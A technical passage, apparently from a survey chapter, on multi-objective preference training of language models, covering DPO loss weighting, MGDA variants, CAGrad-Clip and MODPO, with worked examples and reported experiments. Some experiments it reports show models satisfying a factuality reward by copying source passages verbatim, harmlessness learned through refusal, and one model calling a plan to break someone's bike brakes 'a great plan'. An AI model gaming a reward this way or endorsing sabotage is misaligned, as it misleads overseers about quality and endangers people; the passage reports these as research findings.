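where $p_c$ is the share of pairs in conflict. A ratio of 1 or more means that the other pairs should offset the harm from the conflicting ones, and ordinary DPO will do. This improves on a plain conflict rate because it takes account of how large the conflicts are. On HelpSteer2, a successor to HelpSteer, 57% of the pairs preferred for helpfulness were worse on length, and the ratio was 0.71. When Liu and Yan deleted the conflicting pairs entirely, training kept only 7–41% of DPO's gain in preference learning on four datasets.

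A developer who wants transparency has another reason to keep conflicting pairs. When two objectives prefer the same response, their components receive the same label, so those pairs can't train the components to differ. HelpSteer has 21,184 pairs with a preference on both helpfulness and correctness, but the two conflict in only about 570 of them (2.7%). A component trained on HelpSteer's correctness labels would be hard to distinguish from a second helpfulness component.

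An experiment by Tsoi and Dönmez shows how much the conflicting pairs can contribute. They retrained the instruction-following reward model on UltraFeedback using only the pairs that conflicted with helpfulness, or only those that did not, and then trained MODPO models with each. At a weight of 0.1 on helpfulness, the model from the non-conflicting pairs wrote 676 words on average and scored 0.475 on instruction-following, below the reference model's 0.509. The model from the conflicting pairs averaged 212 words and scored 0.511, with a small loss of helpfulness. The two sets of pairs also differ in size and content, so conflict may not be the only cause. But we would expect this result if both objectives' labels reward length, because where they disagree, the instruction-following labels have to reflect something other than length.

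## Training one policy on a separate loss for each objective

Once each objective has its own labels, the simplest design is to compute a DPO loss for each one and train a single model (or policy, as reinforcement learning researchers call it) on the weighted sum:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathbf{w}}=\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\mathcal{L}_i .$$

Zhou and colleagues used this method, which they call DPO loss weighting, as a baseline, and MODPO outperformed it. DPO loss weighting needs no reward model and very little new code. However, a weight of 0.4 on a loss has a different effect from a weight of 0.4 on a reward.

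### Mixing losses mixes probabilities

Let $d$ be the model's implicit reward difference between responses A and B, and let $p_i$ be the probability that a label for objective $i$ favours A. The expected weighted loss on this pair is

$$-\bar p\,\log\sigma(d)-(1-\bar p)\,\log\sigma(-d),\qquad \bar p=\sum_{i} w_i\,p_i ,$$

which is lowest when $\sigma(d)=\bar p$. The model therefore learns the weighted average of the objectives' probabilities, and its reward difference is whatever number corresponds to that average. In the drain example, that difference is 0.40, the same as for pooled labels and 0.1 below the weighted sum of the rewards. Loss weighting and pooling agree because multiplying a loss by 0.4 has the same effect as drawing 40% of the labels from that objective.

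The error grows well beyond 0.1 when one response is dangerous. In the table, A's lead in helpfulness stays at 1.5 while A becomes more and more harmful.

| Harmlessness difference | Weighted sum of rewards | Best fit to the weighted losses |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| −2 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| −3 | −0.30 | 0.04 |
| −6 | −1.50 | −0.03 |

With $\beta=0.1$, a difference of −1.5 divides the odds of A against B by about 3 million, while a difference of −0.03 reduces them by less than a third. Making A even more harmful would hardly lower the odds further, because the best-fitting difference never falls below −0.04.

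The weight on an objective caps how much that objective can change the average probability. With a weight of 0.4, harmlessness can lower the average by at most 0.4, however bad the response is. With a weight of 0.3, response A would be preferred with a probability of at least 57% even if following its advice were certain to kill someone. A developer could raise the weight, but that would also make the model more cautious about trivial risks. The advantage of the cap is that an objective can't dominate the others just because its rewards are on a larger scale.

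According to Shirali and colleagues, the two kinds of mixing agree when the average of the sigmoids is close to the sigmoid of the average, which is true when the reward differences are small. For example, with differences of +0.3 and −0.2, both methods give 0.10.

With three or more responses, mixing can also favour one with a lower average reward. In another of their examples, one group of users gives long summaries a reward of 4, medium ones 1 and short ones 0. A second group swaps the rewards for long and short summaries, and a third gives medium summaries 1 and the others 0. Long and short summaries each average 1.33 and medium ones average 1, but DPO ranks medium summaries first. Loss weighting would produce the same result if three equally weighted objectives replaced the groups.

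*Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (2025) explicitly mixes probabilities by defining its training target as the weighted average of the objectives' preference distributions over a list of responses, but it has the same cap on severe harm.

The figures in the table rest on several assumptions:

- There are only two responses, and the model can fit this pair without affecting others.
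- Annotators label the pair on both objectives.
- The labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, and there are enough of them to reveal the probabilities.

Real datasets often have just one label per objective on each pair. If the two labels on the drain pair conflict, the best fit is a probability of 0.6 for A. These weights give the same split on any conflicting pair, whether the harm is mild or severe. The model can learn about severity only from similar pairs, where annotators should agree more often about severe harm.

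If the objectives' datasets have no prompts in common, the weights may matter even less. A flexible enough model could fit every helpfulness pair and every harmlessness pair exactly, and it would then be optimal for any positive weights. In practice the weights still affect the result, because the model fits all the pairs with the same parameters and training stops early.

### When the gradients conflict

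Training changes the parameters in small steps against the gradient of the loss. With several losses there are several gradients, and a step that lowers one loss can raise another. Suppose a model has only two parameters, and the gradients are $g_1=(1,0)$ and $g_2=(-2,1)$. Their plain average is $(-0.5,0.5)$. A small step of size $\eta$ against it changes the losses by

$$-\eta\,(1,0)\cdot(-0.5,0.5)=+0.5\,\eta,\qquad -\eta\,(-2,1)\cdot(-0.5,0.5)=-1.5\,\eta .$$

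The second objective improves and the first gets worse, even though they have equal weights. *CORD* (2026), a paper on combining reinforcement learning with distillation, calls a negative inner product between two gradients a gradient conflict. Here the inner product is −2. A conflict always slows progress on each objective compared with using its own gradient alone. It reverses progress on the first objective only if $w_2\,|g_1\cdot g_2|$ is larger than $w_1\,\|g_1\|^2$.

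Both objectives can still improve in this example. The combination $0.7\,g_1+0.3\,g_2=(0.1,0.3)$ is the shortest vector that any weights can produce, and a step against it lowers both losses by $0.1\,\eta$. The multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) recalculates the weights at every step to find this shortest combination. The second objective improves more slowly as a result, by $0.1\,\eta$ instead of $1.5\,\eta$.

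Gradient conflicts between objectives can be common. In *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), pairs of objectives often had opposing gradients 30–55% of the time late in training. Those experiments used reinforcement learning, so the rate for DPO could be quite different.

No choice of weights can resolve the conflict on the drain pair, because the objectives' gradients on a single pair differ only in the factor $q-p_k$, which Vu and colleagues use to score queries. At the start of training, the model gives A a 50% chance, so the factors are −0.32 for helpfulness and +0.23 for harmlessness. The gradients point in opposite directions and their shortest combination is zero, so MGDA would never update the model if it trained on this pair alone. Any probability between 27% and 82% is Pareto-critical, meaning that no small change improves both objectives. Gradient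 methods are useful only because a batch contains many pairs, whose gradients point in different directions.

### MGDA-Decoupled

Training with MGDA stalls when an objective is nearly solved, because that objective's gradient is close to zero and the shortest combination of gradients puts almost all the weight on it. One remedy is to rescale every gradient to length one, but this discards the information about which objectives are still far from solved.

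Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska (2026), in *MGDA-Decoupled*, divide each gradient by its loss instead. At every step, their algorithm computes a DPO loss and gradient for each objective and then solves

$$\min_{c_1,\dots,c_k\ge 0}\;\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i\,\frac{\nabla\mathcal{L}_i}{\mathcal{L}_i}\Big\|\qquad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i=1 .$$

It applies the resulting weights to the original, undivided gradients and passes the sum to a standard optimiser. The reasoning is that the loss divided by the length of its gradient roughly estimates the distance to the optimum, so objectives that seem further away get more weight.

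MGDA-Decoupled worked well on a toy problem with two parameters and two losses that share an optimum. At the starting point the losses are similar, but one gradient is about eight times as long as the other. MGDA-Decoupled reached the optimum in 265 steps, compared with 319 for the version with gradients of length one and 1,201 for equal fixed weights, while ordinary MGDA never reached it.

The distance estimate assumes that each loss can fall to about zero, as the toy losses can, but a DPO loss can't do so when annotators are inconsistent. If they prefer response A to response B 82% of the time, the lowest possible loss on that pair is 0.47. The algorithm will therefore keep giving extra weight to an objective with noisy labels, because its loss stays above zero even after the model has learned everything it can from them.

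Applying the weights to the original gradients also removes MGDA's guarantee that every objective improves. With the same gradients, $(1,0)$ and $(-2,1)$, and losses of 0.6 and 0.5, the weights are 0.74 and 0.26, and the combined gradient is $(0.22,0.26)$. A step against it lowers the first loss by $0.22\,\eta$ but raises the second by $0.17\,\eta$. The guarantee holds when the losses are equal, as at the start of DPO training, when each is $\log 2$.

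Vári-Kakas and colleagues tested the algorithm on UltraFeedback's four objectives with two small models, Gemma-2-2b-it and Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. They trained on about 49,000 prompts, with $\beta=0.5$ because training was unstable at lower values. GPT-4o compared each model's responses with UltraFeedback's highest-scoring response to the same prompt. The table gives the win rate minus the loss rate for overall quality, in percentage points.

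| Training method | Gemma-2-2b-it | Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 13.8 | −64.1 |
| One DPO loss on summed scores | 14.6 | −62.3 |
| Separate losses, equal weights | 14.8 | −60.1 |
| GroupDRO (more weight on higher losses) | 15.3 | −60.9 |
| MGDA, gradients of length one | 14.4 | −60.1 |
| MGDA-Decoupled | 16.0 | −59.4 |

MGDA-Decoupled came first for both models, but it beat equal weights by only 1.2 points for Gemma and 0.7 for Qwen. On individual objectives, it led equal weights by 0.3 to 1.4 points. Vári-Kakas and colleagues describe this as strict dominance, but they tested for statistical significance only against the starting models. For Qwen, switching from summed scores to separate losses added 2.2 points, about three times as much as switching from equal weights to MGDA-Decoupled.

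UltraFeedback is also a poor test of a method for handling conflict, because its conflict rates are low. Vári-Kakas and colleagues acknowledge that its objectives overlap and expect larger gains where objectives oppose each other, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, but they did not test this. They add that DPO's penalty for moving away from the reference model may also reduce conflict, since it acts on every objective in the same direction.

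MGDA-Decoupled sets each objective's weight from the losses and gradients, so the developer can't choose a balance such as 0.6 on helpfulness and 0.4 on harmlessness.

### CAGrad-Clip

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* describes a method that does take the developer's weights for the objectives. It adapts CAGrad, a multi-task learning algorithm that starts from the average gradient and adjusts it to favour whichever objective is doing worst. One step of the adapted version, CAGrad-Clip, works as follows.

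1. Compute the gradient $g_i$ of each objective's DPO loss, and the weighted sum $g_0=\sum_i w_i\,g_i$.
2. Find correction weights $p_i$, which sum to one, by minimising $G_p\cdot g_0+c\,\|g_0\|\,\|G_p\|$, where $G_p=\sum_i p_i\,g_i$. The constant $c$, between 0 and 1, limits the size of the correction.
3. Reduce any $p_i$ that is larger than the developer's weight $w_i$ to $w_i$. This is the clipping.
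4. Recompute the correction with the clipped weights, rescale it to length $c\,\|g_0\|$, and add it to $g_0$.
5. Take a step against the result.

Without clipping, the correction can override the weights the developer chose. In a small example with weights of 0.05 and 0.95, CAGrad gave the first objective a correction weight of 0.69, which clipping reduced to 0.05.

The next table applies each rule to the gradients $(1,0)$ and $(-2,1)$. Changes in loss are per unit of step size, and the plain average and CAGrad-Clip use equal weights.

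| Rule | Combined gradient | Change in first loss | Change in second loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (−0.50, 0.50) | +0.50 | −1.50 |
| MGDA | (0.10, 0.30) | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| MGDA-Decoupled, losses 0.6 and 0.5 | (0.22, 0.26) | −0.22 | +0.17 |
| CAGrad-Clip, $c=0.4$ | (−0.22, 0.50) | +0.22 | −0.93 |
| CAGrad-Clip, $c=0.8$ | (0.07, 0.50) | −0.07 | −0.37 |

CAGrad-Clip is a compromise between the average and MGDA. At $c=0.4$, the value used for the instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, it reduces the damage to the first objective but does not prevent it. At $c=0.8$, the value used for the base models, both objectives improve.

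The paper proves that, with a small enough step size, any point to which the method converges is both Pareto-critical and a critical point of the weighted loss $\mathcal{L}_{\mathbf{w}}$. This is reassuring for a developer who cares about the weights, but it also means that the method cannot fix the problem with severe harm, because the target is still the weighted sum of losses. On the drain pair, CAGrad-Clip and plain loss weighting have the same optimum, a difference of 0.40. CAGrad-Clip can still change the path that training takes, which in a large network affects where training ends up.

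The proof assumes exact gradients, but training uses small batches. The paper acknowledges this and notes that a Pareto-critical point need not be on the Pareto front. It does not estimate how many labels each objective needs.

The first experiments used 92,858 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, which people had labelled for quality. The second objective was conciseness, and the shorter summary was always labelled as the better one, so this objective needed no further human labelling. In 60% of the pairs, the summary with the better quality label was the longer one. With unequal weights, plain loss weighting and AMoPO (another method without reward models) generally improved the objective with the larger weight and worsened the other, while CAGrad-Clip improved both. CAGrad-Clip also had the best Pareto front across five settings of the weights, for both Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B.

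The results on BeaverTails were more mixed. GPT-5.1, instructed to put harmlessness first, compared CAGrad-Clip's responses with those of the two baselines for four models. At a helpfulness weight of 0.8, CAGrad-Clip won all eight comparisons, with win rates from 53.0% to 76.5%. At 0.5 it lost three of the eight, and at 0.2 one of its win rates was only 43.4%. The paper attributes the weaker results to CAGrad-Clip giving up a little harmlessness for much more helpfulness when the weight on harmlessness is high, which such a judge would penalise. Every reported win rate is a multiple of 1/166, so the test set was probably small, and a result of 53% could easily be due to chance.

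In one example, harmlessness had a weight of only 0.2 and a user announced a plan to break the brakes on someone's bike. The AMoPO model called it a great plan. The model trained with plain loss weighting advised against it, but then suggested that the other person might not know how to fix brakes. The CAGrad-Clip model told the user not to do it and said it was illegal. The example was chosen to illustrate the paper's method, so it is weak evidence of how often the models differ in this way.

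CAGrad-Clip also had a setting to tune, $c$, that plain loss weighting lacks. The experiments used values from 0.4 to 0.8 depending on the model. Some of CAGrad-Clip's advantage may come from tuning $c$, although results on Qwen3-4B changed little for values between 0.35 and 0.45.

### What a developer can see

Separate losses make training more transparent, because a developer can log each objective's loss, the length of its gradient, and whether that gradient conflicts with the others. In the drain example, fitting the weighted sum would lower the helpfulness loss from 0.69 to 0.59 and raise the harmlessness loss from 0.69 to 0.80. A developer who logged only a single pooled loss would see it fall from 0.69 to 0.67 and would not know that one objective had improved at the other's expense. The weights that MGDA-Decoupled and CAGrad-Clip calculate are also worth logging, since they show which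 objective the algorithm favoured at each step.

A high loss for one objective in the logs could mean that it conflicts with another objective, that its labels are noisy, or that the model hasn't finished learning it. The CAGrad-Clip experiments also tracked a margin for each objective on 2,000 held-out pairs, based on how much more probable the preferred response was under the model. This margin doesn't subtract the reference model's log-probabilities, so it partly reflects the model's preferences before training. Shorter texts tend to have higher probabilities, which would raise the conciseness margin from the start.

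The finished model doesn't keep the objectives separate, because it has one set of parameters and one implicit reward. A difference of 0.40 between A and B could be split between the objectives in as many ways as after ordinary DPO. A developer can't recover the split from the training logs, which record averages over batches rather than values for individual responses. The developer can still measure how often the model agrees with held-out labels for each objective, but this requires only the labels and works equally well on a model trained with a single loss.

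## MODPO: one model for each weighting of the objectives

MODPO, the method of Zhou and colleagues, trains the model toward the weighted sum of the rewards rather than the weighted average of the probabilities. For the drain pair, this gives a difference of 0.50 between A and B, compared with 0.40 under loss weighting. MODPO uses preference pairs for only one objective and reward models for the others. The developer has to fix the weights before training, so each weighting needs its own model.

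### From the weighted reward to the loss

The derivation starts from the equation that DPO uses backwards, with the weighted reward in place of a single one:

$$\sum_{i} w_i\,r_i(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathbf{w}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Here $\pi_{\mathbf{w}}$ is the best model for the weight vector $\mathbf{w}$. Let objective $k$ be the one that supplies the preference pairs. Solving for its reward gives

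$$r_k(x,y)=\frac{1}{w_k}\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathbf{w}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\sum_{i\neq k}w_i\,r_i(x,y)+\beta\log Z(x)\Big).$$

The annotators' choices depend on the difference in $r_k$ between the two responses, and $Z(x)$ cancels from that difference as it does in DPO. Write $d_\theta$ for the trained model's implicit reward difference between the preferred response and the other one, and $\Delta\hat r_i$ for the same difference according to a reward model for objective $i$. The loss is then

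$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MODPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_k}\left[\log\sigma\Big(\frac{1}{w_k}\,d_\theta-\frac{1}{w_k}\sum_{i\neq k}w_i\,\Delta\hat r_i\Big)\right].$$

The second term inside the sigmoid, the margin, removes the other objectives' share of the total so the remainder can be compared with labels for objective $k$ alone. The factor $1/w_k$ corrects the scale. If helpfulness has a weight of 0.6, the total includes only 60% of the helpfulness difference, but the annotators judged the full difference.

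In the drain example, the pairs come from the helpfulness data and the best model has a difference of 0.5. Subtracting harmlessness's share, $0.4\times(-1)$, gives 0.9, and dividing by 0.6 gives the true helpfulness difference, 1.5. This matches the 82% of helpfulness labels that favour A.

At the start of training, $d_\theta$ is zero, so the loss depends only on the margin. If an annotator prefers A, the value inside the sigmoid is $0.4/0.6=0.67$ and the loss is 0.41. If the annotator prefers B, which is also the safer response, the value is −0.67 and the loss is 1.08. The second label produces a gradient about twice as large. In general, a helpfulness label has more influence when the preferred response is also the safer one.

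Unlike loss weighting, MODPO does not cap how much severe harm counts against a response. If A is worse than B by 6 in harmlessness, the best difference under MODPO is −1.5, whereas loss weighting stops at −0.03. This works only if the reward model gives a difference of −6. A reward model trained on comparisons may not, because the labels are nearly the same for a difference of −6 as for one of −4.

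Zhou and colleagues prove that subtracting the margin does not limit which rewards the loss can represent. With correct reward models and enough labels, MODPO therefore has the same optimum as multi-objective RLHF, which trains a reward model for each objective and then uses reinforcement learning on their weighted sum. The scale of each reward model's scores matters, because halving all the scores has the same effect on the margin as halving that objective's weight. A developer using a public reward model should check that its score differences predict how often annotators prefer one response to another.

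### Two stages of training

1. **Margin reward models.** The developer trains a reward model for every objective except $k$, or downloads one. These models do not depend on the weights, so the developer needs them only once.
2. **Language models.** For each weight vector, the developer starts from the reference model and trains a new model on objective $k$'s pairs with the MODPO loss.

The published code for the loss has two more lines than DPO's. For the margin reward model in the safety experiments, Zhou and colleagues trained a language model with ordinary DPO on harmlessness labels and used its implicit reward as the score. When $w_k$ is 0, the MODPO loss divides by zero, but this harmlessness model is already the one a developer would want at that setting. When $w_k$ is 1, the margin vanishes and the loss is ordinary DPO.

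If every objective has a reward model but none has human preference pairs, the developer can still use MODPO by labelling pairs at random. The best prediction for a random label is 50%, so training drives the value inside the sigmoid to zero. The model's reward difference then equals the weighted sum of the reward models' differences.

The second stage uses only the prompts in objective $k$'s dataset, so harmlessness can influence training only on those prompts. If the helpfulness pairs are all about recipes and spreadsheets, both responses will usually be harmless, the margin will be close to zero, and the model will learn little about safety, however good the harmlessness model is. BeaverTails avoids this because annotators labelled the same pairs for both objectives.

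### Reading an objective back by subtraction

A developer can also use the calculation that turned 0.5 back into 1.5 to estimate the helpfulness difference from a finished model. The inputs are the model's implicit reward difference, the weights, and the harmlessness difference.

Suppose the margin reward model underrates the danger and gives −0.5 instead of −1. Training still makes the value inside the sigmoid match the helpfulness labels, so $(d+0.2)/0.6=1.5$ and the model's difference settles at 0.7. With $\beta=0.1$, training now multiplies the odds of the dangerous answer by about 1,100 instead of 148. If the developer later reads helpfulness back with the true harmlessness difference, the result is

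$$\frac{0.7+0.4}{0.6}=1.83.$$

The helpfulness labels were accurate and the model fitted them perfectly, but the estimate is too high by 0.33 because of an error in the harmlessness model. If $\varepsilon_i$ is the error in the difference for objective $i$, the error in the estimate is

$$\sum_{i\neq k}\frac{w_i}{w_k}\,\varepsilon_i .$$

It grows quickly as the weight on helpfulness shrinks. The next table keeps the same error of 0.5 in the harmlessness model.

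| Weight on helpfulness | Model's difference, A minus B | Helpfulness read back (true value 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.63 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.83 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 2.25 |
| 0.2 | −0.1 | 3.50 |
| 0.1 | −0.3 | 6.00 |

A developer will rarely know the true harmlessness difference. The obvious substitute is the margin reward model from training, which gives $(0.7+0.2)/0.6=1.5$. This helpfulness estimate is correct because the error cancels, so the result doesn't show that the reward model underrates the danger by half. Finding the error requires fresh harmlessness labels or an independent harmlessness model.

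Imperfect training adds an error that does not cancel. If the model's difference is off by 0.1, the helpfulness estimate is off by 0.17 at a weight of 0.6 and by 1 at a weight of 0.1, whichever reward model the developer subtracts.

With two objectives, the developer can limit both errors by taking the preference pairs from whichever objective has the larger weight, so that the ratio $w_i/w_k$ never exceeds 1. This requires preference pairs and a margin reward model for both objectives. Zhou and colleagues compared versions that took the pairs from helpfulness with one that took them from harmlessness, and found that they performed similarly. However, they tested on BeaverTails, where the two objectives share prompts, so the choice could matter more when each objective's dataset has different prompts.

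### The original experiments

Zhou and colleagues released MODPO in 2023 and published it at a conference in 2024. They tested it on two tasks with 7-billion-parameter models, which are small and old by current standards.

For safety, Zhou and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B and used 10,000 pairs from BeaverTails. In a controlled version of the experiment, they relabelled the pairs with two public reward models and later used the same two models to score the trained models' responses, so the scores measured what the labels had rewarded. At $\beta=0.1$ and $\beta=0.5$, MODPO's fronts were at least as good as those of multi-objective RLHF. MODPO did somewhat better on helpfulness, and RLHF slightly better on harmlessness. Zhou and colleagues think this may be because a model can be harmless by refusing to answer, which is easy to learn through reinforcement learning. MODPO's advantage was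 larger at $\beta=0.5$, but those models had also moved a little further from the reference model.

MODPO beat DPO soups and loss weighting at both values of $\beta$. The paper suggests that loss weighting did worse because it learns two objectives at once from noisy labels. Another, simpler reason may be that the scores measured rewards, and loss weighting does not optimise the weighted sum of rewards.

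They then trained on the original human labels and compared each model's responses with the reference model's. GPT-4 judged harmlessness, and the older GPT-3.5 judged helpfulness because GPT-4's content policy did not allow it to rate the helpfulness of answers to dangerous questions. MODPO again had a better front than RLHF.

The other task was answering questions from Wikipedia passages, using a dataset called QA-Feedback. Its annotators marked irrelevant text, factual errors and missing information, and also compared answers for overall quality, which supplied the preference pairs. A public reward model for relevance, factuality or completeness supplied the margin, so this task needed no first stage. MODPO consistently beat RLHF at similar distances from the reference model. Zhou and colleagues scored the answers with the same reward models used in training, so the scores would not show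 whether either method was exploiting errors in those models.

They also tried three objectives together on this dataset. They first used relevance, factuality and completeness, but a model can improve factuality and completeness by copying the source passage, so they ran a second experiment with overall quality in place of completeness. MODPO beat RLHF in both experiments.

MODPO's clearest advantage over RLHF was in computing time. On the safety task, training one model took 4.0 GPU hours with MODPO and 13.8 with RLHF. On question answering, it took 9.4 hours with MODPO and 34.0 with RLHF. At those rates, training six models for the safety task would take 24 GPU hours instead of about 83.

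Zhou and colleagues list three limitations besides the assumption that preferences combine linearly. Automatic evaluators judged all the results, and the experiments used at most three objectives and did not include harder tasks such as long conversations or mathematical reasoning.

### Later tests by other researchers

More recently, Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues (2026) filled some of these gaps in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy*, using MODPO to train Mistral-7B to respond to people seeking mental health support. They surveyed 335 people with recent experience of a mental health disorder, then had GPT-5 play patients based on the survey answers and judge the responses. They used preference pairs for empathy and a safety reward model for the margin, weighting each objective 0.5. The table gives each model's average win rate against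 the other six.

| Training method | Empathy | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on empathy only | 93.6% | 47.8% |
| MODPO | 77.6% | 62.6% |
| Joint loss (weighted differences for both objectives in one sigmoid) | 70.8% | 62.7% |
| Merging an empathy model with a safety model | 52.5% | 58.4% |

MODPO raised safety by about 15 points and lowered empathy by 16. Its safety score was no better than the joint loss's, but its empathy score was significantly higher.

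Beikzadeh and colleagues then trained a model on six objectives, including safety. Patients strongly preferred it overall, but its safety advantage over the untrained model was small and no longer statistically significant. With two objectives, MODPO had won the direct comparison on safety by 69.8% to 29.7%. The researchers attribute the drop to training pressure spreading over more objectives. With six equally weighted objectives, safety's weight would be 0.17, so a developer who considers safety essential should not let its weight fall automatically when adding objectives.

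In this study, six licensed clinicians also compared the six-objective model's responses to 100 questions with the untrained model's, without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained model on every criterion, though their agreement with each other on overall preference was only slightly above chance. They saw no responses from the other training methods, so their judgments don't show whether MODPO is better than those methods.

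MODPO looks weaker in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), where it is a baseline for the paper's own method. After training on a mixture of PKU-SafeRLHF and UltraFeedback, the MODPO model gave harmless responses 69.4% of the time and had a helpfulness win rate of 75.0%. Ordinary DPO on the same mixture reached about 56% and 71%. MO-ODPO, a conditioned model, reached 95.0% and 69.1%, so it was far safer than MODPO but somewhat less helpful. However, each method appears with only one balance of the objectives, so a MODPO model with more weight on harmlessness might have come closer to MO-ODPO.

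Huang and colleagues also ran tests with truthfulness as a third objective, using two base models and two datasets. In all four combinations, MODPO's model was more harmless than ordinary DPO's but less truthful. With Llama-3 and HelpSteer2, for instance, the share of harmless responses rose from 51.9% to 71.0%, while the truthfulness score fell from 66.5 to 62.1. Adding an objective to the margin evidently does not guarantee that the model improves on it.

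### The number of models

Training a single MODPO model takes little compute, but training a range of them may take much more. If the weights move in steps of 0.2, five units of weight are shared among $n$ objectives, which gives $\binom{n+4}{5}$ possible weightings.

| Objectives | Models in the grid | Of these, models with $w_k=0$ | GPU hours at 4.0 per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 24 |
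| 3 | 21 | 6 | 84 |
| 5 | 126 | 56 | 504 |

Halving the step to 0.1 would raise the number of models for five objectives to 1,001. The loss divides by $w_k$, so it can't be used when $w_k=0$. A developer can train those models on another objective's pairs or with random labels. They make up 44% of the models for five objectives with a step of 0.2.

Storage is less of a problem than training, because each model can be a small adapter on a shared base model. *Which Preferences to Train On?* notes that people usually want far more weightings than there are objectives. It reports that training its own conditioned model takes a tenth of the resources needed to train a model for each weighting, but that comparison was with reinforcement learning, which takes more resources than MODPO.

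Evenly spaced weights also don't produce models with evenly spaced scores. In one family of MODPO models trained by Tsoi and Dönmez, moving the weight on helpfulness from 0 to 0.2 raised the helpfulness score by 3.2, while moving it from 0.6 to 0.8 raised it by only 1.3. *One Model for All* (2026) reports a more extreme example from reinforcement learning, using a toy environment with rewards for gathering wood and for fishing. The behaviour of models trained on different weighted sums did not match the weights, and one reward often dominated. A developer may therefore need to train some models, measure them, and then train more with weights that fall in the largest gaps.

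### Covering the weights in between

Tsoi and Dönmez tested whether a developer can provide models for new weightings of the objectives without further training. They trained Alpaca-7B on 9,000 response pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, with helpfulness and harmlessness as the objectives, using helpfulness weights of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. They also trained models directly at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 as targets for two ways of reusing existing models.

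- **Nearest-model selection** uses the trained model whose weight is closest to the target.
- **Adapter merging** averages the adapters of the two models on either side of the target, with more influence for the closer one. In this study every target was exactly halfway, so both counted equally.

Public reward models scored the responses to 700 test prompts (665 of them unique). The table shows how far each method's scores were from those of the directly trained models. It omits the target weight of 0.5 because the three-model set already contains a model with that weight.

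| Method | Average gap in helpfulness | Average gap in harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest of six models | 1.06 | 2.32 |
| Nearest of three models (weights 0, 0.5 and 1) | 2.01 | 2.79 |
| Merging neighbours from the six | 1.11 | 1.18 |

Merging came closest to direct training overall, but no method matched it reliably. Merging was not detectably different from direct training in five of ten comparisons, compared with two of ten for the nearest of six models.

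The figures for nearest-model selection depend heavily on an arbitrary tie-breaking rule. Every target was equally close to two of the six models, and Tsoi and Dönmez chose the one with the lower weight. Based on their published scores, choosing the higher weight would have cut the average harmlessness gap from 2.3 to about 0.8 but doubled the helpfulness gap to about 2.1.

The next table lists all eleven directly trained models in order of weight. A higher harm score is worse.

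| Weight on helpfulness | Helpfulness | Harm | Helpfulness after merging | Harm after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.24 | −2.37 | | |
| 0.1 | −0.22 | 2.53 | −0.90 | −0.29 |
| 0.2 | 0.99 | 2.10 | | |
| 0.3 | 1.24 | 5.54 | 1.41 | 4.37 |
| 0.4 | 2.42 | 5.82 | | |
| 0.5 | 3.46 | 7.94 | 3.51 | 8.09 |
| 0.6 | 4.47 | 9.86 | | |
| 0.7 | 3.54 | 10.58 | 5.09 | 10.86 |
| 0.8 | 5.80 | 11.76 | | |
| 0.9 | 4.75 | 11.97 | 6.81 | 12.42 |
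| 1 | 8.48 | 13.20 | | |

The model at 0.7 is both less helpful and more harmful than the one at 0.6. The same is true of 0.9 compared with 0.8, and of 0.1 compared with 0.2. Three of the five target models are therefore off the Pareto front, at least by these average scores. Merging missed the target at 0.9 by 2.06 points of helpfulness because the merged model was more helpful than the directly trained one, though it was also 0.45 points more harmful.

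A large gap in this study therefore doesn't always mean that merging failed. Tsoi and Dönmez trained each model once, so the irregular scores could be chance variation between training runs, and a second run at 0.9 might score differently. They recommend merging to fill gaps and training directly when the exact behaviour at a weight matters. Given these results, a developer who trains directly should still compare the new model with the models at neighbouring weights before using it. The two parts of the study, including the experiments on predicting conflict, used about 1,252 GPU hours in total.

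### Flipping the sign of the margin

A developer can reverse an objective in the margin by changing its sign, with no new labels. Tsoi and Dönmez did this with verbosity on HelpSteer, keeping the same helpfulness pairs. At a weight of 0.1 on helpfulness, the model trained towards longer responses averaged 528 words and the one trained towards shorter responses averaged 41. At 0.9, the averages were 429 and 275. We would expect the gap to narrow as the weight rises, since the margin disappears at a weight of 1.

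Some of the 528 words were repetition. When Tsoi and Dönmez generated the responses again with their repetition controls, the averages at 0.1 fell to 210 and 33 words, so changing the sign still made a more than sixfold difference.

The same feature makes sign errors dangerous. If a developer flips the harmlessness margin in the drain example, the model's difference settles at 1.3 instead of 0.5, and training multiplies the odds of the toxic advice by about 440,000. The mistake doesn't show in the training loss, because the value inside the sigmoid is 1.5 in both cases and the model fits the helpfulness labels equally well. It would be easy to make with BeaverTails, whose public harmlessness model gives higher scores to more harmful responses. Zhou and colleagues reversed the sign of these scores before using them as a reward.

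### What a developer can inspect

The margin reward models are the easiest part of MODPO to inspect. A developer can run them on any response, compare their scores with held-out labels, and correct them before training any language models. They also give the difference in harmlessness between the two responses in every training pair, so the developer can find and read the pairs with the largest margins. Every language model in the family uses the same margin reward models, so the developer only has to check them once.

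Such checks can still miss unintended ways of satisfying the reward. In the QA-Feedback experiments, some models with a low weight on overall quality avoided factual errors by copying passages word for word from the source. Those answers did contain few errors, so the factuality reward model scored them correctly, and the problem was visible only in the language models' responses.

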